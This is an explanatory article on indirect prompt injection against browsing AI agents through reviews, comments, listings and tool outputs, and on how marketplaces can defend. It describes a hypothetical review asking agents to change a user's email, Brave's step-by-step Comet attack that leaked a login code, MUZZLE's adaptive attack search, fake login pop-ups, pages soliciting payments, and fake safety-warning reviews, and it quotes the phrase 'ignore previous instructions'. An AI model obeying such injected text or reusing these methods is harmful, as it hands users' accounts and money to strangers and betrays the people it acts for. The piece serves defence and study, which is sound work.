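# Keeping payments and other sensitive actions away from user-generated content that AI agents may read

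## Why can a review or comment make an agent act against its user?

An AI agent is a language model that reads web pages or the output of other software and takes actions for a user, such as clicking, typing or calling tools. Browsing agents are now ordinary consumer products. Perplexity builds one into its Comet browser, and Anthropic and Google offer Claude and Gemini as agents inside Chrome. The open-source project Browser Use lets developers use a model to control a standard browser. These agents often work where the user has already logged in, so they can reach the user's mail, shopping accounts and saved cards.

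The pages that AI agents read often have many authors. A shop's product page combines the shop's own description with customer reviews, and a forum consists almost entirely of members' posts. Anyone who can post on these pages can write instructions to the agent, and the agent may follow them. Developers have not found a way to make a language model reliably ignore such instructions, so much of the design work has gone into limiting the damage an agent can do after obeying one.

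### A lamp, a review and a stored card

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the best-reviewed lamp under $40 on a marketplace where customers can post reviews and message sellers. Each account has a stored card and a settings page for the email address and password. Under one lamp, after two lines of ordinary praise, a reviewer has asked any shopping agent to change the account's email address to one the reviewer controls. An agent that complies may still buy the lamp, but it also hands over the account, because password resets now go to the reviewer, who can lock the user out and spend on the card.

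User-generated content, such as reviews, comments, profiles and messages, is text, images or files that people other than the site's owner publish on the site. Untrusted content is a broader category that covers anything on a page the owner cannot vouch for, including sellers' listings and advertisements. Such content is common. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) cites measurements that found third parties on 92% of pages, and a median of 66 third parties on the thousand most popular sites.

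The reviewer's request is a prompt injection, which is text put where an agent will read it in order to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. Security writers call the injection "indirect" when the text arrives through a page, email or file and the attacker never talks to the agent. The text doesn't have to be technical. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares the method to phishing and gives almost the same example as the lamp, a comment on a holiday listing or in a review that is meant to obtain the user's credit card details.

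Changing an email address is a sensitive action, meaning one whose consequences can be harmful or hard to undo. So are making payments or transfers, changing passwords and sending messages in the user's name. Some injections try only to influence a choice the user has asked the agent to make. OpenAI describes an apartment listing whose text persuades the agent to recommend it regardless of the user's criteria, and a lamp seller could try the same. The agent would then buy the wrong lamp, which is harder to prevent than an email change nobody requested because the agent has permission to buy a lamp.

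### Observe, choose, act

A browsing agent works in a loop. The model chooses each action, and ordinary program code, called the harness, does everything else. At each step, the harness captures the current page as text, a screenshot, or both. The text comes from the DOM, the tree of elements from which a browser builds a page, and from the accessibility tree, a parallel description that browsers prepare for screen readers. Iqbal explains that the harness numbers each element, the model returns an action and a number, such as "click element 1582", and the harness performs the click. With a screenshot, the model gives coordinates instead. The harness then captures the changed page, and the loop repeats until the model reports that the task is complete.

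For the lamp, this might mean a search page, four or five product pages with their reviews, a basket and a checkout. Earlier pages often remain in the context window, which is all the text a model has when it chooses its next action. A review the agent read on the third page can still influence what it does on the eighth.

The model acts on the page only through the harness, which can block or delay any action the model chooses.

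Converting a page to text also discards each element's type and origin, which the browser uses to limit what the element can do. In a browser, a button can submit a form but a paragraph cannot, and code from one site cannot read another site's data. After conversion, in Iqbal's example, a third party's advertisement and the site's own checkout button are both just text. A paragraph still cannot submit a form itself, but it can lead the agent to submit one.

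Older defences against hostile posts do not help much here. Sites strip scripts out of reviews before publishing them, but this does not remove instructions written in ordinary English. Browsers ask for permission before a site can use the camera, and they show the site's address at the top of the window, but these checks rely on a person looking at the page and performing each action. When an agent changes the email address, the marketplace receives a normal request from a logged-in customer.

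### One sequence of tokens

The model does not reliably keep its user's words apart from a stranger's. At each step it receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, the task history and the current page, all joined together and split into tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Google's guidance for agent developers (Chrome for Developers, 2026) describes the result as "a single sequence of tokens" and concludes that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) reports that Browser Use, at the time, put fixed instructions first, then details such as open tabs, the current address and the time, and the page's HTML last. The fixed instructions contained no warning about commands in page text. Putting the page last added to the risk, because models tend to give disproportionate weight to the beginning and end of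 what they receive.

Prompt injection looks like SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the customer's text separately so that the database never interprets the text as a command. In December 2025, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that language models may have no equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next token and has no separate machinery for instructions and data. He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", an older term for a privileged program that someone without its privileges can manipulate into using them. Programmers can repair a classical confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently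 confusable" and says designers should plan for attacks that succeed.

Developers use role tags to mark which parts of a chat model's input are the user's messages and which are the output of a tool, such as a fetched page. They train the model to obey the user and to treat tool output as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined whether the model's internal activations preserve this distinction. They wrapped identical web text in different tags and trained small classifiers to recover the tag from the activations. Because the text was the same each time, the classifiers could learn only the tag's effect. The researchers then wrapped real users' messages in tool-output tags. Across four open models, the classifiers still identified this user-sounding text as the user's, giving the user role an average probability of 76 to 88% and the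 tool role never more than 20%.

In another experiment, Ye and colleagues hid the same command, to send a secret file to an outside server, in web pages under 212 different framings. Some framings were plain statements that the user had written what followed. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent complied 2% of the time where the command registered least as coming from the user and 70% where it registered most. The models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and larger ones have not been tested this way, so these percentages may not apply to today's leading products. The result helps explain why attackers so often write in the user's voice.

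A model may follow an attack even if it can recognise it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, tested fifteen models on pages containing injections. Each model classified the page in one run and carried out a user's task on it in a separate run. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed the injection, the same model had flagged that page as an attack in the classification run. Presumably a model notices more attacks when it is asked to look for them than when it is busy with a user's task.

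Could better training close the gap completely? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it cannot. Suppose an observer sees one of the model's internal representations and must guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, each being equally likely. The lowest error rate that any method can reach is

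P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie, from 0 when their distributions are identical to 1 when they do not overlap at all. The error reaches zero only without any overlap. For single words at the input, overlap is certain, because the word "send" enters the model as the same list of numbers whether the user or a reviewer wrote it. Deeper in the model, where surrounding words have altered those numbers, the authors assume the overlap and do not prove it, which is the weak point of the argument. The theorem also rules out only a perfect guarantee and is silent on how often attacks succeed. It exempts systems in which a separate program, outside the model, decides whether an action may go ahead.

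### The Reddit comment and the Comet browser

The best-documented case of a stranger's comment steering a browsing agent appears in *Agentic Browser Security*, published on 20 August 2025 by Chaikin and Sahib of Brave, which makes a competing browser. They staged the attack themselves and reported no victims.

A user of Comet opens a Reddit post. One of the comments contains instructions to the assistant, concealed behind a spoiler tag, the Reddit feature that blurs text until a reader clicks on it. The user presses the button that summarises the current page and does nothing further. Comet passes part of the page to its model without separating it from the user's request, and the agent starts to follow the comment:

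1. It opens the user's account page at Perplexity and reads the email address there.
2. It goes to a variant spelling of Perplexity's web address, which counts as a different domain and so gets around the existing login, and requests a one-time login code for that email address.
3. It opens Gmail, where the user is already logged in, and reads the code.
4. It posts the email address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment.

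Whoever wrote the comment can now read the reply and take over the user's Perplexity account. The attacker needed only the ability to post a comment, not control over Reddit, Gmail or Perplexity.

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July. Perplexity acknowledged it and deployed a first fix on 27 July, but a retest the next day found the fix incomplete. Brave's final test on 13 August suggested that the flaw was fixed, and Brave published its post a week later. It then added a note that further testing had shown Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack, and that Brave had reported it again. Perplexity's head of communications, however, said "This vulnerability is fixed", according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*, which also notes that the company gave no public breakdown of which weaknesses it had addressed. Two months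 after the August fix, Brave found new ways to attack Comet through screenshots, and the developer Simon Willison (2025) could not tell from Brave's report whether vendors had fixed the latest flaws.

Brave has a commercial interest in reporting the flaw, since it offers its own assistant with similar problems, as The Decoder's *Brave discovers a security flaw in Perplexity’s Comet browser* points out. But Perplexity did not deny the flaw, and its own contractor, the security firm Trail of Bits, had found much the same flaw earlier. The firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes an audit from April 2025, before Comet's launch, in which a request to summarise a page was enough to send the user's Gmail messages to an attacker's server. The auditors' pages imitated a security check, a system notice or a message from the user. One fake system notice worked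 only while it contained accidental misspellings; when the auditors corrected them, the agent recognised the fraud. Perplexity's security lead says the audit helped the company close these gaps before launch. Brave's demonstration came three months after the audit.

It remains unclear what Perplexity changed inside Comet in the summer of 2025. Its published work since then has concentrated on detection. The company claimed that its BrowseSafe system detects 91% of attacks, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes*, which would leave about one attack in eleven undetected. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, contrasts Comet, which runs without further approval once a user has started it, with OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which stops for approval before sensitive operations. Sahib has since argued, in *Prompt injections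 in agentic browsers*, that Brave's later findings in other products show an industry-wide weakness rather than one company's carelessness.

### What a harmful outcome needs

For the Reddit attack to work, the attacker's text had to reach the model, and the agent had to be able to take the harmful action. If Comet had left the comments out of what it sent to the model, the model would not have seen the attacker's instructions. If its summarising function had been unable to open Gmail or post a reply, the comment could have done little more than spoil the summary. David C's rule for estimating potential damage is to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can call.

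The lamp is a harder case than the summary because the user wants the agent to weigh the reviews and make a purchase. Untrusted text therefore has to be read in some form, and a payment has to be possible. But buying a lamp doesn't require changing the email address. Each practice that site owners and agent developers use either keeps strangers' text away from the model or puts the sensitive action where an agent that has read such text cannot complete it alone.

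## How often are such instructions found, and how often do they work?

Injected instructions are rare on the public web, and only a small share of those researchers have found were in reviews and comments. The security firms Forcepoint and Zscaler have each found pages that tell agents to send money, but neither firm has confirmed that anyone lost money. Agents do much worse in tests where researchers tailor the injected text to a particular agent and task, and they often do what the attacker wants.

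The amount of injected text on the web depends mainly on how many people have chosen to write it so far, and it could change quickly. The rate at which agents follow such text is a separate quantity that depends on the agent and the attacker's skill.

### A search of 1.2 billion addresses

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) made the fullest count, in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website), about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions" and its variants, and found 27,860 matches. Tutorials and news articles about prompt injection use the same phrases, so two reviewers sorted the matches, partly in groups of near-identical ones, and kept only text that served as an instruction to a model. That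 left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight pages in every million.

The researchers attributed 80.6% of the injections to the site operators themselves. More than half of those were in HTTP headers, the technical data that a server sends with a page and that visitors don't see. Another 17.6% came from third parties who publish job advertisements or listings on someone else's platform. Users' comments and posts on forums, blogs and social media accounted for 220 injections (1.8%) on 127 pages, or about one page in nine million.

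Few of the injections would hurt an agent's user much. Khodayari and colleagues added results from two search services for internet-connected servers, bringing the total to 15,387, and sorted them all by purpose. The most common template, with 3,504 copies, instructed the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. Many others forbade AI companies to reuse the page, or tried to expose automated visitors by asking any AI to include a certain word in its reply. Some 1,040 promoted a product or other content, 502 demanded a positive review, and 13 tried to obtain secrets or the model's hidden instructions. None of the study's categories covers payments or account changes. On this evidence, sellers trying to get an agent to recommend their products are a more common problem than reviewers trying to take over buyers' accounts.

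The researchers note that their count is a lower bound. Common Crawl contains little social media and few pages that require a login, and an agent with access to its user's accounts does much of its work on such pages. The search also missed text inside images and most text in languages other than English, and it could miss injections that a site shows only to visitors it recognises as AI agents.

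The choice of search phrases is a bigger problem for reviews and comments. If a reviewer writes that shopping agents should first update the account's email address, the search would miss the review because it contains none of the usual phrases. The study reports that 99% of the injections tried to override the model's task outright, but a search built largely on override phrases was bound to find mostly those.

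Google also scanned Common Crawl and had the same difficulty with educational pages. Its sample was 2 to 3 billion pages a month and included forums and comment sections but no social media, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. The scan found pranks, attempts to keep agents away, search engine optimisation, helpful guidance for AI systems and some malicious attacks, according to SecurityWeek. Google saw no "significant amounts of advanced attacks", as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. It found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Khodayari and colleagues, who cite this figure, point out that Google didn't estimate how common injections were, so the rise could be from a very small number.

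### Pages that ask agents for money

In April 2026 Forcepoint published ten prompt injections found on live websites (Sewani, *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*). One contained a PayPal link, an amount of $5,000 and the steps for confirming the payment. Another directed agents to a Stripe payment page for a supposed donation.

The PayPal text was in an HTML comment, a note in the page's source code that browsers do not display. Normally only someone who can edit the page can write one. The donation request was in the page's metadata, which visitors cannot edit either. Of the other eight texts, three were also in HTML comments and four were hidden with styling. The last, a command to delete files, was visible in a box on the page, and Sewani does not establish who put it there. He identifies none of the ten as a review, comment or message from a site's user.

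Some of the ten look like jokes or protests by the site's owner. One tells the AI to write a poem about corn, and another asks it to credit the site's author and keep mentioning cows. Sewani takes the PayPal text more seriously, arguing that the exact amount, link and steps show that its author meant agents to execute it immediately. He infers this from the wording and does not report that any agent paid.

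The sites described in Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, which drew press coverage in July 2026, clearly belonged to attackers. One imitated the documentation of a Python library, a package of ready-made code. The attackers had filled it with keywords so that an agent looking for help with the library would find it in search results. They placed text off-screen saying that the agent needed a $3 licence key to fix an error. They repeated the message in JSON-LD, a format that sites use to describe themselves to search engines and that some agents may trust more than ordinary page text. The agent could pay by card or send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to the attackers' wallet, and the page then generated a fake key. The page showed the same payment options to human visitors.

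Zscaler built an agent with a browsing tool, a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it on this site in a sandbox where no real money could move. Four of the 26 models it tested paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler does not report how many times it ran each model, so these results don't show how likely an agent is to pay on a given visit.

The second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and its hidden text instructed models to treat the fake address as the official one. One model accepted the address when Zscaler supplied other web pages but not DeBank's own, and a different model accepted it when given only the fake page. No model accepted it when given the genuine site for comparison.

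Zscaler's report does not show that anyone lost money to these pages. The wallet on the Python site had received payments, but they were larger than the price of the fake key, and Zscaler suspects that they came from earlier attacks. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, mentions "financial losses", but only in a summary labelled "AI generated". Both firms sell products that block pages like these, which gives them a reason to describe the threat in strong terms. The payment requests they found were all in parts of a page that ordinary visitors cannot edit.

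### How models respond to the injections already online

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections they had found would work. They drew 100 distinct ones at random, each with the page it came from, and had 13 models summarise the pages in four different formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. They read every answer and found that the model had followed the injection in 81 runs, or 1.6%.

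The format of the page mattered more than the size of the model. When the researchers stripped each page down to plain text, models followed 3.9% of the injections, and the smallest models followed 8%. With the HTML left in place, or with a structured snapshot of the page as the browser displays it, the rate was 1.1%. With the server's complete raw response, it was 0.2%. The researchers think markup helps because the model can tell from it that most of these injections are hidden. Part of the improvement with raw responses is illusory, though, because they are very long and the model failed with an error in about a quarter of those runs.

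An injected review appears on the page as an ordinary visible review, so it gives no such clue in any format. The lower rates for HTML and snapshots are therefore a poor guide to how models treat user-generated content.

In six runs the model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway, for instance by warning about the page and then switching to German as the injection had asked. These models could only write a summary, with no accounts to misuse and no further steps to take. An agent that can take actions might do better or worse.

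### Text that an ordinary user could post

The WASP benchmark tests agents that take actions, running them on working copies of web applications. It puts injections where anyone with an account could write, such as the description of an issue (a bug report or request) on the code-hosting site GitLab, or a post on a forum modelled on Reddit. The benchmark's makers chose these places by hand and wrote the injections from fixed templates. According to *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026), most of WASP's attacks succeed only in part, meaning that the agent starts on the attacker's goal but does not finish it.

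MUZZLE itself is a program that searches for injections that do finish. Its attacker needs a private copy of the agent to practise on, and after that only an ordinary user's account. The search has four stages:

1. MUZZLE gives the agent a harmless task and records everything that passes between the agent and its model.
2. It ranks the places on the visited pages where an outsider could put text, by how likely the agent is to read and act on them.
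3. It writes an instruction for the best place and tries it on the model alone, inside the recorded context, rewording it until the model starts to deviate from the user's task.
4. It plants the text and runs the whole agent. If the attack fails, MUZZLE works out why, then changes the wording or moves to the next place.

Syros and colleagues first used it on Browser Use running GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They tested eleven combinations of site and goal five times each. In total, the agent adopted the attacker's goal in 43 of 55 runs and completed it in 18. One combination resembles the lamp example. The user had asked the agent to look through a classifieds site and enquire about an item, and the attacker wanted it to change the account's email address. The agent adopted this goal in four of five runs and changed the address in one.

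Replies worked best on all three sites where MUZZLE planted text: replies to a listing, replies to a forum post and comments on an issue. New posts on the forum mostly failed, because other posts pushed them down the page before the agent saw them. Replies are also the easiest thing for a stranger to publish.

Sometimes the agent failed because the goal was too hard to complete. One goal was to install a webhook, a setting that automatically forwards a code repository's activity to an outside address, which required filling in a long form. The agent pursued that goal in four of five runs and never completed it. In other runs, GPT-4o began an irreversible action and then returned to the user's task. How much protection such incomplete attempts give depends heavily on the model and the agent built around it. Each row below totals 15 runs, five for each of three goals.

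| Site | Agent and model | Took up the goal | Completed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | Browser Use, GPT-4o | 12 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Forum | Browser Use, GPT-4.1 | 10 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Forum | Browser Use, Qwen3-VL-32B | 9 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Code hosting | Browser Use, GPT-4o | 11 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Code hosting | Agent-E, GPT-4o | 9 of 15 | 7 of 15 |

On the forum, GPT-4.1 and Qwen completed every attack they started. Agent-E splits the work between a planner and a second component that operates the browser. The planner receives only a report of whether each step succeeded, so it cannot detect that the second component has started following an attacker's instructions. Low completion rates that result from limited ability will probably rise, because developers are working to make agents better at finishing long tasks.

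The most successful attack on Browser Use with GPT-4o targeted passwords. The model did not readily comply when injected text told it outright to reveal the user's login details. MUZZLE then presented the request as a verification step and sent the agent to a fake login page, where it entered the username and password in four of five runs.

MUZZLE can retry within a run, so 18 out of 55 is the rate at which a search succeeded. The chance that an agent obeys any one text it reads may be much lower. Five runs per goal is also a small sample. None of the agents had a dedicated defence against injection, so a commercial product with one might do better. Syros and colleagues reported the attacks to the makers of both agents and had received no reply by 16 June 2026.

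### When the attacker owns the whole page

*LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is entirely about fake login pages. The researchers copied 80 real web pages and added a pop-up to each, with text that presented login as necessary for the agent to continue. The pop-up's button led to a login form that the researchers controlled. A language model wrote the text for each page, and the program revised it unless two other models, acting as test readers, both chose the login button. The attacker is assumed not to know the user's task or which agent will visit.

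The researchers ran 1,175 ordinary tasks on these pages, such as searching for information or comparing items, and gave the agents invented personal data. With Browser Use and four models, agents on average clicked the false login button in 93% of runs and typed the personal data into the form in 86%. With GPT-4o in three agent designs, agents typed in the data in 79% of runs on average, with a range of 68 to 89%. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 were the most consistent at filling in the form once they had clicked. Guo and colleagues suggest that an agent's persistence with a task helps the attacker. Adding warnings and supervising the agent's actions lowered these rates but did not stop the attack.

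This is a phishing site, so its results should not be used to estimate how often attacks in reviews or comments work. A reviewer cannot put a pop-up on a marketplace's page, but may be able to send an agent to a page that has one, as happened in MUZZLE's password attack. The text in the reply then only has to get the agent to the attacker's page, which carries out the rest of the attack.

### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

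Syros and colleagues tested how much an attacker gains by being able to revise the text. They took goals that MUZZLE had already achieved and ran each one ten times with MUZZLE's injections and ten times with WASP's fixed template. The template succeeded in 10% of runs on the code-hosting site, none on the forum and 50% on the classifieds site, averaging 20%. MUZZLE's injections succeeded in 90%, 90% and 80% of runs on the same sites, averaging 86.7%. Choosing goals that MUZZLE had already achieved favours MUZZLE, so the true gap may be smaller. Even so, testing this agent on the forum with the template alone would have found no successful attacks.

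A low success rate of a fixed set of attacks may mean that the agent resists injections in general, or only that it resists the wording in that set. Developers can train a model or tune a filter on published attacks, which lowers the success rate of those attacks even if other wordings still work. An attacker can test new wordings on the agent privately, as often as he likes, and post only those that work.

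If each new wording has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others, an attacker who tries 100 wordings has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one that works. The attacker can then post it wherever people use the same agent. The search can be quick, as a representative successful run of MUZZLE took about 15 minutes.

Few of the people who write injections on the public web seem to be practising on particular agents yet. In Khodayari and colleagues' collection, 54 templates account for 95% of the injections, and about two-thirds of the archived pages already had an injection a year earlier. Their rate of 1.6% is for static text of this kind, most of it aimed at crawlers and search tools, so it is a poor estimate for an attacker who has practised on a particular shopping agent.

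### From a rate to a number of hijacks

Even a small rate can produce many hijacks, meaning cases in which an agent follows injected text. The expected number is

H = V × q × r

where V is the number of pages that agents visit, q is the share of those pages that contain an injection, and r is the share of injections that an agent follows when it reads them.

The crawl found injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion addresses, so q is about 0.0000081, and agents would meet an injection about 8,060 times in a billion page visits. With r at 1.6%, from the summary tests, about 126 of those encounters would end in a hijack. Counting only the 127 pages where users had posted the injection, there would be about 106 encounters and fewer than two hijacks. If attackers succeeded 86.7% of the time, as MUZZLE did in its comparison with WASP, there would be about 7,000 hijacks from all injections and 92 from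 those posted by users.

The calculation assumes that the search found every injection, and that agents taking actions follow injected text as often as models writing summaries do. It also assumes that the 100 texts in the test represent what agents would encounter, but the test weighted each distinct text equally, while a few templates dominate the injections on the web. Visits need not be independent, because expected values add up either way. Most of these hijacks would be harmless, since the most common injection is a request for random numbers.

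The least realistic assumption is that agents visit pages in the same mix as the crawl. Agents go where their users want to buy or read something, and an attacker can choose to post there. At the same 1.6% rate, one injected review on a product page that agents open 100,000 times would produce about 1,560 hijacks. That is more than twelve times as many as a billion visits to average pages would produce. A marketplace's risk therefore depends far more on how many agents read its busiest product pages than on how rare injections are across the web.

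## Which published text should a site treat as possible instructions, and how can it mark it?

A site should treat all text it did not write as possible instructions to an agent, even text as short as a display name. To find that text, it needs a list of the fields outsiders can fill in. Moderation then removes some attacks, and the site can label the remaining text using WebMCP, a proposed web standard. Attacks can still succeed because moderation can miss a planted review that reads exactly like an honest one, and an agent can ignore a label.

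### The fields outsiders can fill

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) lists user reviews and third-party content in iframes (frames that show one site's page inside another's) among the places where an injection can reach an agent. A marketplace has many more. Its developers can start with the forms and the database, noting who can write to each stored field and which pages include it. They can then capture the busiest pages as DOM text and as an accessibility tree, as a harness does, and trace every string back to its author. This second step catches text that never enters the database, such as an advertiser's frame, and text that sighted visitors don't see, such as alt text (image descriptions that screen readers speak).

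For the marketplace that sells the lamp, the inventory might begin like this:

| Field | Author | Where an agent meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Review title and text | Buyers | Product page, search snippets |
| Questions, answers and comments | Any account holder | Product page |
| Display name | Any account holder | Beside every review, answer and message |
| Listing title and description | Sellers | Search results, product page, basket, checkout, order history |
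| Photos, with their alt text and file names | Sellers and reviewers | Product page |
| Messages | Buyers and sellers | Inbox, notification emails |
| Support tickets and attachments | Any customer | The support team's own software |
| Embedded feeds and advertisements | Outside companies | Home page, product page |

The seller's title for the lamp also appears in the basket and at the checkout, so the page where the agent pays contains text written by a stranger. Listings deserve at least as much attention as reviews, because in the crawl of 1.2 billion addresses, listings and job advertisements contained far more injections than users' comments and posts.

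Support tickets put a different agent at risk. If the marketplace's staff use an agent to sort tickets, a customer's text reaches a model that may have access to thousands of accounts.

The inventory should also include text derived from other people's text. If the marketplace uses a model to condense 400 reviews into a paragraph headed "What buyers think", any of the reviewers may have influenced that paragraph, even though the marketplace's software generated it.

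Some fields don't need free text. The marketplace can replace uploaded file names with generated ones, limit display names to a single short word, and check that a delivery date is a valid date, so that the field can't contain a sentence. These changes take little work and, unlike screening, remove a field from the problem completely.

### What moderation removes

Sites often allow some formatting in posts, which can hide words from people while leaving them readable to a model. A site can strip colours and font sizes, delete invisible characters, and publish the rest as plain text. *Voluntary Servitude* (Zendel, Levy and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 70% of the injections in the same crawl were in markup that only a machine reads. But site operators, who control their own markup, wrote most of those injections. A reviewer who can't hide an instruction can still write it openly. If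 Reddit had no spoiler tags, readers would have seen the comment in Brave's demonstration, but Comet would have received the same words. The main benefit of stripping hidden text is that customers and moderators see what agents see and can report it. Stripping doesn't remove words inside a photograph, so the site has to extract and check those separately.

A site can screen each post before it goes live with a classifier, usually a small model trained on known injections. Zendel and colleagues tested two such detectors, an open one from ProtectAI and the commercial Lakera Guard. ProtectAI's detector flagged 46% of ordinary injections, which give the model a command, and none of the genuine reviews. Lakera Guard flagged 84% of those injections and 8% of the genuine reviews.

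When attacks are rare, a filter that holds 8% of honest reviews will hold far more honest reviews than attacks. If the marketplace receives 10,000 reviews a day and ten contain injections, then at Lakera's rates the site would hold about eight of the ten along with some 800 honest reviews. Only about one held post in a hundred would be an attack. Attackers can also retry. With 16% of injections passing, an attacker who tries ten independent wordings has about an 83% chance of getting at least one published. Limiting submissions per account slows this down.

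Human moderators can catch some instructions planted in posts. A person who reads a lamp review that asks shopping agents to change an email address will probably notice. Moderators need to check edits as well as new posts, because an attacker could otherwise get a harmless review approved and then rewrite it. Private messages are harder to moderate because buyers and sellers expect them to arrive at once and may not want the marketplace's staff to read them. Reviews that contain nothing odd are the hardest for moderators to catch.

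### Reviews that pose as safety warnings

Zendel and colleagues studied such reviews. The reviews described a hazard at competing businesses and recommended the attacker's business as the safer choice, but contained no instruction to a model. An agent that treated them as true would rule out the competitors by its own reasoning, to protect its user.

The researchers built one page of reviews and listings for each of ten travel services, such as taxi drivers and surf schools, and fabricated a quarter of the reviews on each page. For each service, they asked for a recommendation in 50 ways and counted how often the model chose the attacker's fictitious company. Across four models, this happened on 60.4% of queries, compared with 66.0% when the planted text gave the model a direct command.

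Several controls suggest that the warning itself caused this. With no planted reviews, the models chose the fictitious company on 0.7% of queries. Planted reviews that simply praised the company raised the rate to 6.8%. Reviews that accused its competitors of unethical but not dangerous conduct raised it to 8.2%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the result for plain praise. Rates varied widely among the six models in the wider test. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the company on 22.5% of queries and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on 86.5%.

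ProtectAI's detector let through all of the fake warnings, and Lakera's let through 78%. To estimate success behind a filter, the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its posts that got through. For Lakera's detector, this gives 47.1% for warnings and 10.6% for commands. The calculation assumes that success falls in proportion to the number of posts removed, but another of their results casts doubt on that. On a page of 120 reviews, four fake ones succeeded 74% of the time and 32 succeeded 78% of the time. If a few surviving reviews are nearly as effective as the full set, a detector that removes a fifth of them may barely reduce the attack's success rate.

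The researchers also put a page of planted reviews online and asked four browser agents for a recommendation, 20 times for each attack.

| Agent | Chose the attacker's listing after fake warnings | After direct commands |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | 100% | 20% |
| Brave's assistant | 100% | 100% |
| Perplexity's Comet | 60% | 0% |
| OpenAI's Codex browser | 20% | 0% |

These agents only made a recommendation. The study didn't test whether a fake warning could make an agent pay a stranger or change an email address, and a warning about lamps that catch fire gives an agent no obvious reason to do either. For the marketplace, this is mostly the old problem of fake reviews, except that an agent reading them may buy the recommended lamp a few seconds later.

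Review platforms learned long ago not to rely on wording to detect fake reviews. Zendel and colleagues cite research on Yelp that found reviewers' behaviour to be a much better sign of suspicious reviews than their language. Later detectors look for groups of accounts that review the same items within a short time. A marketplace has this behavioural data, which a visiting agent lacks. The marketplace can also accept reviews only from people who bought the product, so an attacker would have to buy four lamps to post four fake reviews of the lamp.

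An extra instruction to the agent cut the attack's success rate from 68.4% to 3.6%. The researchers told three models to treat a safety claim as unverified if few sources made it, or if the accounts making it resembled each other in wording or timing, and to look for independent support before ruling anyone out. The models still mentioned the hazard in nearly every answer but rarely acted on it. The attackers in this test did not know about the rule, and one who did could spread the story over more accounts and vary the wording. The rule would also delay action on the first honest report of a dangerous lamp until another customer reported it, a drawback the study did not measure.

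### A separate channel for agents

WebMCP, short for Web Model Context Protocol, lets a page offer an agent a set of named functions, called tools, so that the agent has less need to work out the page's buttons. It borrows the form of its tools from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to servers. With WebMCP, the tools are in the web page the user has open:

1. The page registers a tool with the browser, giving it a name, a description in ordinary English, a schema that lists the inputs it accepts, and a function to run.
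2. The agent gets the list of tools from the browser.
3. The agent calls a tool with suitable inputs, such as a product number.
4. The browser runs the function inside the page, with the user's login, and returns the result to the agent.

A site can do this in JavaScript or by adding attributes to its existing HTML forms.

Google Chrome Labs' demonstration page *WebMCP* presents tools as faster and more secure than reading a web page, which it describes as vulnerable to prompt injection. This is partly right, because a tool that returns a price leaves out the advertisements and comments around it. But a tool that returns reviews still includes whatever the reviewers wrote, and Chrome for Developers warns agent builders about such "contaminated outputs" from otherwise trustworthy sites.

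A tool's name or description can also contain an injection, and the agent reads both before it calls any tool. Huang (2025), in *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, gives the example of a weather tool whose name includes a command to reveal the user's location. A marketplace could create this problem by accident if it registered a tool called "Ask" followed by a shop name that the seller chose. The marketplace's staff should write every name and description, and text from outsiders should appear only in the tools' outputs.

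### Chrome's advice to sites

Chrome for Developers (2026) published security guidance for sites in June and revised it on 1 September. It describes three hints, which are true-or-false labels that a site attaches to a tool:

- `untrustedContentHint` marks a tool whose output includes user-generated content or data from outside the site.
- `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that doesn't change anything, which helps the agent decide when it needs to ask the user.
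- `consequentialHint` marks a tool with significant or irreversible effects, such as booking travel or transferring money, so that the agent or browser can ask for confirmation before running it.

The guidance also covers `exposedTo`, a list of other origins that may use a tool when one site is embedded in the other. Without it, other origins can't see or call the tool. The marketplace can leave it out unless a partner needs access. The setting doesn't protect against a malicious review, because the review comes from the marketplace's own origin, through a tool the user's agent is allowed to call.

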